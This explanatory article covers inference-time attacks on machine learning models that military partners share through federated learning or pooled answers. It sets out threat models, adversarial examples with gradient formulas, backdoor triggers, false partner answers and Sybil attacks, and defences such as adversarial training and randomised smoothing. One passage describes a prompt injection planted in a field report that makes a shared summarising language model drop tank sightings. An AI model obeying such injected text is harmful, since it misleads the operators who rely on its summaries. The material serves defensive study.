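# Inference-time attacks on machine learning shared between military partners

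## How military partners share machine learning, and what an inference-time attack is

An inference-time attack on machine learning makes a trained model give a wrong answer when somebody uses it. The attacker may alter the photograph that the model has to classify, or may have tampered with the model months earlier so that it fails in response to a particular signal. Every organisation that relies on such models faces this problem, but armed forces that share them are more exposed because each partner depends on data, software and answers that others produced and it cannot fully inspect.

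A partner is any nation, service or unit that contributes data, a model or answers to a shared system. Partners with a standing agreement form a coalition. An ad-hoc grouping comes together at short notice, and its members may join or leave during an operation.

### Training and inference

Suppose five partners, A to E, fly drones over the same region and want a classifier that recognises vehicles in the drones' images. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, in this case tank, truck or bus. The partners and all the numbers given for them are hypothetical.

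Such a classifier is normally a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Even small networks have many weights. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) used two networks to read handwritten digits, one with 199,210 weights and the other with 1,663,370.

Training sets the network's weights. They start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. A program runs the network on images that people have labelled, measures how far its answers are from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this on small batches of images until the error stops falling. After that the weights stay fixed.

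Inference means running the trained network on a new image. The network outputs one number per class, and the numbers sum to 1, for example 0.7 for tank, 0.2 for truck and 0.1 for bus. Engineers call these class probabilities, and the software reports the class with the highest one. The name is slightly misleading, because a network can assign 0.99 to a wrong class, and an attacker can exploit that.

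### Cooperating when learning, inferring or acting

To help partners decide at what point to pool their efforts, *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) divides the life of a military model into three phases. In the learn phase, training produces the model. In the infer phase, the model turns inputs into outputs, and in the act phase, people or machines use those outputs. The phases form a cycle, since the results of an action can be used to improve the model.

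Partners can cooperate in any of the three phases. In the learn phase, they build one model that all of them can use. In the infer phase, each partner runs its own model and shares its conclusions. These may differ even when the models are identical, because one partner may see the vehicle from the side and another through a thermal camera. In the act phase, partners coordinate their actions, or at least tell each other what they are doing.

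Verma and colleagues distinguish two modes for the learn phase, using the United States, the United Kingdom and a scenario partner called Kish as examples. In data-sharing mode, the partners send their training data to whichever of them has the computing power (the United States in this example), and that partner trains a model on all of it. In model-sharing mode, each partner trains a model on its own data and sends only the model to a fusion server, which merges the models. Partners choose model sharing when the data sets are too large to send or would reveal something sensitive. For instance, A's photographs would show the other four how much detail A's cameras pick up from a given height.

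Sharing models instead of data has a drawback for security, because only the owner of the data can inspect them. When all the data arrive in one place, what Verma and colleagues call a "data curator" can reject contributions of low quality or little value. Without that check, the merged model can go wrong even if nobody attacks it. B may label as "lorry" what A labels as "truck", C may never have photographed a bus, and D's images may be much coarser than the rest. In a small demonstration in the paper, three sites measure the same electronic component under different conditions and each learns a different curve. A naive merger of the three models fits the true curve badly. The fit becomes reasonable when the sites exchange a few samples, or when the system uses each model only in the range of conditions that its data cover. Verma and colleagues also derive a rule for when a partner gains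 from sharing at all, which depends on how much noise comes in with the new data.

This work was part of a US–UK research programme called the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA). According to its *Final Report* (2021), the programme ran from 2016 to 2021 and joined the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory with an IBM-led consortium of universities and companies. About 70 academic and research staff took part, and the programme funded about 36 doctoral students. It did basic research and produced several hundred external publications, open-source code and early demonstrators, not equipment for troops.

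The *Final Report* repeatedly gives the same reasons for studying shared learning. Military data are scattered, and even allies are reluctant to share them. Radio links between units in the field have low bandwidth and often break. An enemy is present and adapts. The partners may also not fully trust one another. For that reason, DAIS ITA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Contested Multi-Domain Coalition Operations*, a list of the programme's AI work, includes defence against attacks by partners alongside defence against the enemy.

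### One round of federated learning

The standard way to share models without sharing data is federated learning. McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the term for mobile phones, which would jointly train a model to predict the next word, for example, while users' messages stayed on the phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) widened the definition to include organisations, and called training between organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, "cross-silo". The five drone partners fit the cross-silo setting imperfectly, because it assumes that participants are almost always reachable and units in the field are not.

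Training goes in rounds, and Avent and colleagues break a round into five steps. For the drone partners they look like this:

1. The server picks the partners that will take part in this round. With only five, it may as well pick everyone it can reach.
2. It sends them the current weights of the shared model, along with the training program.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own images and ends up with a slightly different set of weights.
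4. Each partner sends back its new weights, or the change from the old ones, and the server merges them.
5. The merged weights become the shared model, and the next round begins.

The rule for step 4 is called aggregation. The rule of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, takes the mean of the partners' weights and counts each partner in proportion to its data. If partner *k* has *n*ₖ images out of *n* in total, and its training has produced the weights *w*ₖ, the new shared weights are

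*w* = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) · *w*ₖ

Suppose A has 4,000 images, B 3,000, C 1,500, D 1,000 and E 500, so their shares are 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. If A returns a value of 0.20 for one weight, B 0.30, C 0.10, D 0.40 and E 0.60, the new shared value is 0.08 + 0.09 + 0.015 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.255. The server does the same sum for every other weight. It never receives the images, so whoever runs it has to trust both the weights and the image counts that the partners send.

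Averaging two neural networks generally doesn't give anything useful. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-reading networks, each on its own 600 examples. The average of a pair had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either original network if both had started from the same random weights, but it was bad if they had started from different ones. This is why step 2 sends every partner the same starting point, which also means that every partner ends up with a complete copy of the shared model. All partners must use the same network design, because averaging combines corresponding weights.

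Federated learning saves bandwidth only if exchanging the model takes less traffic than sending the training data. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025), a paper on language models shared between allies, lists this commonly cited saving among the method's advantages for military coalitions. The digit reader with 1.66 million weights takes up about 6.7 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Sending it out and back for a hundred rounds adds up to about 1.3 gigabytes per partner, so a partner with two hundred photographs of five megabytes each would cause less traffic by sending the photographs. Averaging reduces traffic by letting each partner do a lot of training between exchanges. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method that exchanges after every training step.

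DAIS ITA put much of its effort into reducing the same bottleneck. Its researchers compressed the updates and wrote a control program that decides how much local training to do before the next exchange. DAIS ITA's *One Shot Federation for Coalition Model Sharing* describes a method that does away with rounds altogether. Each partner sends a statistical description of its data, and the server generates artificial samples from the descriptions and trains the joint model on them. The partners need not be online at the same time. The method got as far as a laboratory demonstration.

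### Training without a server

Somebody has to host the server, and the others have to rely on the host. A faulty or compromised server can disrupt training, spoil the model for all participants and expose information about their data (*Don't Reach for the Stars*, 2025). In a coalition, the host is also an interested party. There may also be no suitable machine. *Practical Federated Learning without a Server* (Dhasade, Pouwelse and colleagues, 2025) lists missing hardware, poor infrastructure and running costs as reasons.

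The alternative is peer-to-peer learning. Each partner trains briefly on its own data, exchanges weights with a few neighbours, averages the weights it receives with its own, and repeats. Avent and colleagues note that no single shared model exists at any point, although the partners' models can gradually converge. How fast they converge depends on which partners are connected. If the five partners are connected only in a line from A to E, anything E's model has learned needs four exchanges to reach A and is diluted at each one. Adding links speeds up convergence but increases network traffic.

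Peer-to-peer training has worked at scale in experiments. A system by Dhasade, Pouwelse and colleagues ran with up to 1,000 participants. It reached a given accuracy 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than conventional serverless methods, with at least 15 times less communication. But the experiments used standard learning tasks, were designed around simulated end-user devices, and did not include jammed links.

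Removing the server helps a defender by eliminating the single point of failure, but it also removes the one place where someone could compare all five contributions side by side. The partners still need someone with the authority to choose the network design and settings, and to find the fault when training fails. Avent and colleagues list robustness against malicious participants among the unsolved problems of the serverless form.

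### Pooling answers instead of models

Partners can also keep their own models and combine only the outputs. Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, call this federated inference and use the term for several techniques that had developed separately. For each new input, a server queries all the models and merges their class probabilities into one answer. The simplest method is to average the probabilities for each class and report the class with the highest average.

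For one drone image, the five partners' answers might look like this:

| Partner | Tank | Truck | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

C's model misidentifies the vehicle, but the group outvotes it. The partners only need to agree on the list of classes, so A can run a large network and E a small one, and neither has to share its weights. However, they need a working link whenever they want to identify a vehicle, whereas a jointly trained model runs without one once it has been delivered.

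DAIS ITA built a serverless version of this for bases at the edge of a network. When a base's own model is not good enough for a certain kind of data, the base queries nearby coalition bases, and automatically generated rules determine how much each reply counts. The system ran in an experimental 5G installation at IBM Research.

### Four routes to a wrong answer

DAIS ITA's *Gradient Free Attacks on Multiple Modalities* warns that "inference-time adversaries" may compromise the decisions of ad-hoc coalition teams. The attacks described there alter images, text and audio. A partner in a shared system needs a wider definition, in which an inference-time attack is any manipulation that takes effect when the model is in use, even if the attacker prepared it during training.

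This definition differs from the usual classification. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the official American terminology for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by whether the attacker mounts them during training or deployment. *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems*, a paper from the DAIS programme, likewise separates models that adversaries poison during training from models that they fool afterwards. But some attacks need both stages, and an officer who sees a tank labelled "bus" is misled whenever the attack was prepared. The definition does exclude sabotage of the training that makes a model bad at everything, because that damage should show up in the first test on ordinary images, before anyone relies on the model.

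Four routes lead to a wrong answer at the moment of use.

**Altered inputs.** The attacker changes the model's input. A small, well-chosen change that a person would barely notice can make a network misclassify an image, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Avent and colleagues report that such changes often reduce the accuracy of image classifiers with only ordinary training to zero on standard benchmarks.

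**Planted triggers.** During joint training, a partner or someone who has broken into its systems teaches the model a hidden rule, for example that any vehicle with a certain painted mark is a bus. This is a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger. The model works normally on images without the mark, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input. In this example, that means planting the rule during training and later painting the mark on a vehicle.

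**False partner answers.** The attacker sends a false answer when the partners' answers are pooled, without changing the image or the models. Suppose that E, in the table above, replies with 0 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. The average for tank drops from 0.56 to 0.44, the average for truck rises from 0.34 to 0.48, and the group reports a truck, even though three of the five partners had the right answer. Dhasade and colleagues study a harder case, in which any minority of the partners (up to two of the five) may send arbitrary answers, and that minority may change from image to image.

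**Injected instructions.** This route applies to language models, not the vehicle classifier. Suppose the five partners also share a language model that summarises field reports. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts a command in a report, such as an order to leave out all sightings of tanks, and the model may follow it as though it came from its operator. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to get text into its input.

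### Inference attacks are a different matter

Inference-time attacks are easily confused with "inference attacks", in which the attacker studies a model or its answers to deduce something about the data behind it. Vassilev and colleagues class inference attacks as privacy attacks. In membership inference the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data, in property inference he learns some general fact about those data, and in data reconstruction he recovers part of their content. In the drone partners' case, membership inference could reveal that C had photographed a certain valley, and so that C's drone had been there, without affecting how well the classifier recognises vehicles.

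Federated learning reduces this exposure but does not end it. McMahan and colleagues mention a simple text model in which a user's update reveals exactly which words the user has typed. They add that attacks on large networks are harder but still possible. One kind of attack can also help an attacker carry out the other. Vassilev and colleagues count model extraction, the theft of information about the model itself, among the privacy attacks. An outsider who has rebuilt the vehicle classifier this way can test altered images on his own copy before he paints anything on a tank.

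## Working out who could attack a shared model and what they would know

An outsider who wants to fool the five partners' vehicle classifier has to rebuild it or guess how it works, while a member of the group already has a copy. Before the partners choose defences, they need to write a threat model, a document that sets out who might attack them and what each attacker would want, know and have access to.

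A threat model also has to state what the attacker cannot do. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can watch everything on the server but not interfere with it, who fully controls up to a fixed fraction of the participants, and who cannot break the encryption. Each part of that description is an assumption, and a defence that relies on it may fail if it is wrong. For instance, a merging rule that tolerates two false partners out of five is not guaranteed to work against three, so the partners should record that they assume at most two, and why. Avent and colleagues ask what fraction would be realistic, and whether an attacker who can break into many participants could also break into the server, but they leave both questions open. For five armed forces, the answers depend on facts such as whether D and E run the same software and would be vulnerable to the same attack.

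### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which supplies standard terms for describing attacks, lists three goals for attacks on predictive models such as the vehicle classifier. In an availability breakdown, the attacker denies others timely and reliable use of the system. In an integrity violation, he makes the system produce the outputs he wants. In a privacy compromise, he obtains restricted information about the data or the model. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on the model.

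Making a classifier call a tank a bus is an integrity violation, but a threat model needs to describe the attacker's goal more specifically. Avent and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which lower a model's accuracy across all inputs, from targeted ones, which change its behaviour on only a few. An enemy who wants to move tanks past the drones would probably prefer a targeted attack, because the partners will stop using a classifier that has become noticeably inaccurate. The entry in the document might then read "make tanks with a certain marking appear as buses, without changing the results for other vehicles".

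Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models. With training data control, the attacker can add or change training images. Model control lets him change the weights, for example by sending false updates, and source code control lets him change the training program or a software library that it uses. With testing data control, he can alter what the model sees in use, for example by painting a tank. Query access lets him submit inputs and see the answers. The sixth, label limit, is a restriction under which the attacker supplies training images but cannot choose their labels. An enemy who knows that B's drones photograph a certain road is in this position, since he can choose what to park there but B's staff label the images. For generative models, the list also includes resource control, the ability to change documents that the model will read.

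Attackers fall into three groups according to how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including its training data, design and settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and say that white-box attacks are analysed mainly to test a system against the worst case. This view is reasonable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but in federated learning the white-box case is normal.

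### Every participant receives the model

Because every partner gets the current weights in each round, any malicious partner may be able to study the model. Avent and colleagues pointed this out in 2019 and concluded that federated learning increases the need for defences against white-box attacks.

Suppose E wants to disguise a tank. With the model's weights on its own computer, E can calculate how changing each pixel would shift the class probabilities, and test as many altered images as it likes. The other partners see none of this. An outsider who had to send test images to someone else's server might reveal the attack by sending so many queries.

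E does not have the other partners' photographs, so by the strict definition of Vassilev and colleagues it is only a gray-box attacker. Avent and colleagues use "white box" for anyone who can inspect the weights directly. Their meaning is the relevant one here because the calculation needs the weights but not the photographs.

A partner may also have an out-of-date copy, which Avent and colleagues call a "stale whitebox". If E leaves after round 40 of 100, it keeps the weights from round 40. E can still test altered images on those weights, hoping the same images will fool the final model. Expelling E stops its updates, but the others have no reliable way to check that it has deleted its copy.

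The classifier would be exposed even if A trained it alone, because A would still have to put it on drones, and an enemy could shoot one down. According to Avent and colleagues, an attacker who has partly compromised a device can query the model on it, and one who has fully compromised the device can read the weights. Federated learning adds to the exposure because the model sits on the training computers of five armed forces before it enters service, and it is only as safe as the worst protected of them.

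Partners that pool answers partly avoid the problem, because E then knows only its own model and the answers it sees. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner look inside, could also limit what a hostile participant sees. However, Avent and colleagues found that the versions available in 2019 had little memory, could not use graphics processors and did not fully prevent leaks through side effects such as timing. Unless the partners have such hardware and have tested it themselves, they should assume that every past and present participant can read the weights.

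### Six possible attackers

*Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), a survey, divides attackers into insiders, meaning the server and the participants, and outsiders, who listen in on the links or use the finished model. Insider attacks are generally stronger because membership lets the attacker do more. For military partners, it helps to separate six cases. The table applies them to the five drone partners, assuming they train the vehicle classifier together, sometimes pool their answers, and share a language model that summarises field reports. Partner A hosts the server, and all links are encrypted.

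| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider: an enemy unit with no way into the partners' systems | Get its tanks past the drones | Black box: knows that a classifier exists and can train a substitute on its own photographs | Its own vehicles, and any text that the partners are likely to collect | Altered inputs, injected instructions |
| Enemy with captured equipment: one of C's drones and a tablet | The same, and to find out what the classifier recognises | White box, but possibly stale: the weights on the drone | The devices, and C's network for as long as the logins work | Altered inputs, injected instructions; with a working login also false answers and planted triggers |
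| Compromised partner: intruders in D's computers | Make marked tanks appear as buses while D seems to behave normally | White box: the current weights in every round, and D's images | D's training data, updates, answers and reports | All four |
| Disloyal partner: E | Hide certain vehicles from the other four, or steer their decisions | White box, plus the group's plans and procedures | Everything that E contributes | All four |
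| Colluding partners: D and E | The same as E's, with the work divided so that neither stands out | White box, plus the images of both | Two of the five updates and answers | All four |
| Host: A, or an intruder in A's server | A model or a merged answer that suits A or the intruder | White box, plus every partner's separate updates and answers | The merging rule, the training program and the final answer | All four |

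Without encryption, the outsider could intercept the weights on their way to a partner and become a white-box attacker without joining the partnership. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) lists such interception among the main threats and treats both the server and the participants as untrusted in its threat model.

Avent and colleagues observe that one bad participant may be insignificant among millions of phones but could have an enormous impact among a few organisations, and here there are only five armed forces. A hostile partner can also take part in every round and adjust its attack as training goes on. Partners can collude without being members at the same time. For example, D could leave the group and tell E what it has learned about the merging rule, and E could attack later.

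The host, A, sees the most because it can read what each partner sends in every round. A also distributes the training program, which gives it what Vassilev and colleagues call source code control over the other four, unless they inspect the program before running it. In Verma and colleagues' system, the server also sends the partners instructions for converting and relabeling their data, and may request a small sample from each.

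A host might also abuse its position to learn about its partners or to gain an advantage over them, without wanting the classifier to mistake tanks for buses. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Next-Generation Underground Mine Safety* (2025) covers mines with different operators that train a model together. Its threat model assumes that everyone follows the rules but is curious about the others' data, which could reveal how much ore a mine has or how many miners it employs. It also allows for the host colluding with some mines to produce a model that favours them. The equivalent here would be A tuning the classifier to its own cameras at the expense of the other four. Avent and colleagues suggest that a well-known host might be "trusted-but-verified", meaning that it could cheat but would very probably get caught and lose its reputation, though this works only if somebody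 can check what the host does.

Training without a server removes the host as a possible attacker but leaves all the others. *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems* reports original experiments with poisoning in systems trained this way.

### Compromise without disloyalty

Trusting E means believing both that its government and officers mean well and that nobody else controls its computers and drones. An officer who has worked with E for years may find its place in the table insulting, but the second belief has nothing to do with E's loyalty. In their list of threats, Avent and colleagues define a hostile participant as someone with full control of a device, "either by design or by compromising the device", and define a hostile server the same way.

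Ukraine's experience shows how an enemy might get that control. In August 2023, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published an analysis of Infamous Chisel, a set of malicious programs that targeted the Ukrainian military's Android devices. They attributed the programs to Sandworm, a Russian state hacking group. According to CISA (2023), the American cybersecurity agency, the programs can give an attacker access to a device, scan its files, monitor its traffic and periodically steal information. Computer Weekly reported that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, found that Russian military intelligence had captured tablets on the battlefield and used the access already set up on them to enter the system and send malicious files to other devices.

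The story of the captured tablets comes from the SBU alone. SecurityWeek noted that the allied analysis does not mention how the malware spread, and described the use of the tablets as an attempt. Nobody attacked a machine learning model, but the case is still relevant because an enemy could use a captured tablet logged in to a shared training system to send updates or answers in its owner's name, without any disloyalty by the soldiers who lost it.

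A false update does the same damage whether E's officers or intruders sent it, but the two cases differ afterwards. A compromised partner will want to help, for example by comparing the update it meant to send with the one that arrived, whereas a disloyal partner can supply a convincing false explanation. The threat model should therefore keep the two cases separate, even though their rows look similar.

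### What coalitions and ad-hoc groupings add

The partners chose federated learning so that nobody else could inspect their data, but this also prevents them from inspecting an attacker's data. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This would stop A from studying D's contribution, but Avent and colleagues warn that it also makes defence harder because the server cannot examine individual updates. Whether to use it depends on whether the partners are more worried about a host that studies their updates or about a hostile partner.

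An unusual update is weak evidence of an attack, even where the server can compare updates. Honest partners' updates can differ because their cameras, labels and mix of vehicles differ. Avent and colleagues also point to ordinary mistakes, such as software that inverts the pixels of every training image, which the server cannot detect directly. They expect such mistakes to be less damaging than attacks but potentially more common.

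Unusual data are also the reason partners cooperate. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* argues that nations contribute different intelligence to a shared model, along with data from different battlefields and weapon systems. If D is the only partner that flies over snow, its updates will differ from the rest because they contain something new. A hostile E can use its white-box access to make false updates resemble the honest ones in size and spread. A server that rejects any update that looks unusual could therefore discard D's updates and accept E's.

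Broken links also make an honest partner look suspicious. When D's update fails to arrive, A cannot easily tell whether the enemy is jamming D, D's battery is flat or D is refusing to cooperate. An update may also arrive several rounds late, after D has trained on an old version of the model. Military planners expect such conditions. Slides from the US Office of the Assistant Secretary for Critical Technologies propose "continuous, defended, federated learning" for units at the edge of a network, over links that an adversary is attacking.

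Ad-hoc coalitions face further problems that long-standing ones do not. Verma and colleagues propose rules that accept data from a partner if its trustworthiness exceeds a threshold. Partners can base an old ally's score on years of shared exercises, but a unit that joined this morning has no record, and there may be no time to examine its computers or test its model properly. Their system generates new rules when a device joins, leaves or changes role, but somebody still has to supply the facts about the newcomer.

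The grouping may not know how many members it has. *Threats to Federated Learning* describes a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as several participants or uses participants that he compromised earlier. Suppose D and E are colluding and E registers two invented units, F and G. The false partners then go from two out of five to four out of seven, which is a majority. A standing coalition can prevent this with a common register of units and cryptographic keys. If each nation issues its own credentials and the others accept them unchecked, the partners cannot rely on the limit of "at most two".

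A research project at Virginia Tech studies this combination of hostile participants and unreliable links in military networks. It focuses on Byzantine attacks, in which compromised participants behave arbitrarily. They may refuse to cooperate, send false information or tell different recipients different things. If E tells A that a vehicle is a tank and tells C that it is a truck, A and C can discover the contradiction only by talking to each other. The project treats the loss of the server as the hardest case, because the remaining units must then agree among themselves on what to learn or what they are looking at, and hostile members can disrupt the agreement.

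The project has four parts. The first is attestation, in which a device proves cryptographically that its data and training program are intact, even when it has little computing power and only occasional contact with the server. The second is a rule for merging updates that limits the influence of false ones and can take attestation results into account. The third would let units train and make decisions together without a server, and the fourth would adjust all these protections to the bandwidth and computing power available at the time. These are objectives, and the project has not yet shown that any of the methods work.

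Attestation would help most against intruders who have tampered with D's software, and much less against a disloyal E that runs the correct program on photographs it has staged. Avent and colleagues mention that a phone might attest that an update came from images taken by its own camera, but those images can still show a decoy.

The plan for working without a server relies on units close together on the battlefield having a similar view of the world, so that they can check one another. This is plausible for two drones of the same type over the same road, but less so when only one has a thermal camera. An enemy who overruns a position may also capture several neighbouring units at once. A threat model that relies on neighbours to expose a false partner should list the units that can see the same vehicle, and the partners should update that list whenever a unit moves, joins or leaves.

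## Protecting a shared model against deliberately altered inputs

E can use its copy of the classifier to calculate which change to a photograph does the most damage (a white-box attack). An outsider has to do the calculation on a substitute and hope that the result carries over to the real classifier (a transfer attack). How much E gains from being an insider depends largely on how the partners share their models.

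### What counts as an adversarial example

Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks*, give a formal definition. If *C*(*x*) is the class that the model assigns to an image *x*, then *x*′ is an adversarial example of *x* when

*C*(*x*′) ≠ *C*(*x*) and ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ₚ ≤ ε

In words, the model's answer changes although the image has changed by no more than ε, the distortion bound. The value of *p* determines how to measure the change. With *p* = ∞, it is the largest change to any single value, and with *p* = 2, it is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Many experiments use *p* = ∞ and ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

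To find the alteration ζ, the attacker looks for the one that raises the model's loss the most:

ζ = argmax *L*(*y*, *x* + ζ, θ), subject to ‖ζ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here *y* is the correct class, θ stands for the weights, and the loss *L* is the error measure that training lowers by adjusting the weights. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Both use the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how fast the loss rises as each weight or pixel changes. A common attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats this ten or more times.

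Small changes to an input can fool a model because their effects add up across many values. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 and the loss changes at a rate of 0.1 per unit of each value. Shifting one value by 8/255 in the direction that increases the loss then adds only about 0.003, but shifting all 3,072 this way adds almost 10.

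### Why an attack on one model works on another

For a small alteration, the loss changes almost linearly:

*L*(*y*, *x* + ζ, θ) ≈ *L*(*y*, *x*, θ) + ζ · *g*

where *g* is the gradient of the model under attack. If ε limits the Euclidean length, the best alteration points in the same direction as *g* and raises the loss by ε‖*g*‖. A transfer attacker knows only the gradient *ĝ* of his substitute, so he moves the image in that direction instead. As Andreina and colleagues show, the loss of the real model then rises by

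Δ*L* = ε‖*g*‖ · *S*, where *S* = (*ĝ* · *g*) / (‖*ĝ*‖ ‖*g*‖)

*S* is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To this approximation, a transfer attack does *S* times the damage of a white-box attack.

A two-dimensional example shows this. A linear model classifies an image with only two brightness values as a tank or a truck. The loss is the truck's score minus the tank's, so the model answers "truck" whenever the loss is above zero. For one image of a tank, the loss is −0.4, the gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, and ε is 0.1.

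| Model the attacker uses | Its gradient | *S* | Change to the image | New loss on the real model | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real model | (3, 4) | 1 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 | Truck |
| A close substitute | (4, 3) | 0.96 | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.08 | Truck |
| A poorer substitute | (5, 0) | 0.6 | (0.10, 0) | −0.10 | Tank |
| An unrelated model | (4, −3) | 0 | (0.08, −0.06) | −0.40 | Tank |

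The attacker only has to push the loss past zero, so in this example any substitute with *S* above 0.8 works. On real images, a white-box attack can push the loss far past zero, so a substitute with much weaker alignment may work.

### Training on attacked images

The standard defence is adversarial training. Before each adjustment of the weights, the program attacks its own current model and adds the altered images, with their correct labels, to the training batch. Formally, it looks for the weights that solve

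min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*y*, *x* + δ, θ) ]

The trainer adjusts the model's weights to minimize its loss (the outer minimum) on images that the attacker has altered to maximize that loss (the inner maximum). Altered images become less effective as the weights change, so the training program has to keep producing new ones. With a ten-step attack, each altered image requires ten extra forward and backward passes through the network, so training on it takes about eleven times as much computation as training on an unaltered image.

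Adversarial training also makes the model worse at ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 adversarially trained models published up to 2024. They come from *RobustBench*, a public ranking that tests every model with AutoAttack, a set of white-box and black-box attacks. The 98 models tested on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255 averaged 87.5% accuracy on ordinary images and 53.4% under attack. The most robust one reached 93.6% and 75.3%. On average, the 98 models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the loss was 8.5 points even though the bound was only 4/255.

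The ranking changes, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model first. Still, a defence that misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images on a ten-class benchmark is far from solving the problem for partners who need to detect tanks.

Protection also falls quickly as the bound grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network trained against ten-step attacks had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

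### Adding noise to obtain a guarantee

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee where adversarial training gives only test results. The software makes many copies of each image, adds random noise to every copy, classifies them all, and reports the most frequent class. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning class comes up with probability of at least *p* (more than one half), then no alteration with a Euclidean length below

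*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, it gives 1.28, so *R* is 0.32. The guarantee holds however the attacker found the alteration, which makes it attractive for partners who all have the weights.

An alteration that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than five times the guaranteed radius of 0.32. Stronger noise would extend the radius, but it also hides the vehicle, which lowers *p* and the clean accuracy. Estimating *p* also slows inference, because the software has to run the model many times. Even if the model gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies of an image, the guaranteed radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.62. A drone's processor may be unable to run the model 1,000 times per image, but a headquarters could do so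 for the few images that somebody is about to act on.

Smoothing also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same. If the model already mistakes the tank for a truck, smoothing will preserve that error. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) mention in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* that researchers have also tried the method in federated learning.

### Painted vehicles

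Both defences assume an attacker who can change every pixel in the image but must keep the change within a small bound. This describes intruders in D's network who can reach the files between the camera and the classifier. They have a reason to keep the change small, because an officer looking at the picture might notice a larger one. The assumption doesn't fit an enemy unit in the field, which can change the vehicle but not the photograph.

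Paint applied to a tank to fool the model has to work from several heights and angles, in sun and rain, and after the camera has blurred and compressed the picture. These conditions may erase fine patterns. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a seven-metre tank is 70 pixels long, and stripes 5 centimetres wide merge into a single colour. The attacker also has no control over the ground around the tank.

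Changing the viewing angle affects the attack much as changing the model does. Suppose the gradient in the two-dimensional example is (3, 4) from one side and (4, −3) from the other, and the loss starts at −0.4 in both views. Paint calculated for one view does not change the loss in the other. The best compromise raises the loss by 0.35 in each, so the classifier still labels the object a tank in both. Attackers therefore look for a pattern that raises the average loss over many simulated views. Such patterns are generally coarser and more conspicuous.

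But the painter doesn't have to stay within a bound of 0.1. At 0.12, the same compromise raises both losses by 0.42 and works from either side. Armies already paint their vehicles in strange patterns, so a patch that would look suspicious on a road sign may pass for camouflage. E can also test the attack beforehand by painting one of its own tanks, photographing it from its own drone, and running its copy of the classifier on the pictures.

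The partners therefore can't use robust accuracy at 8/255 to estimate how often a painted tank would go undetected, though it is useful for comparing defences under the same conditions. To estimate the risk from paint, they would have to photograph painted vehicles with their own cameras at the heights they fly.

### When one partner attacks another

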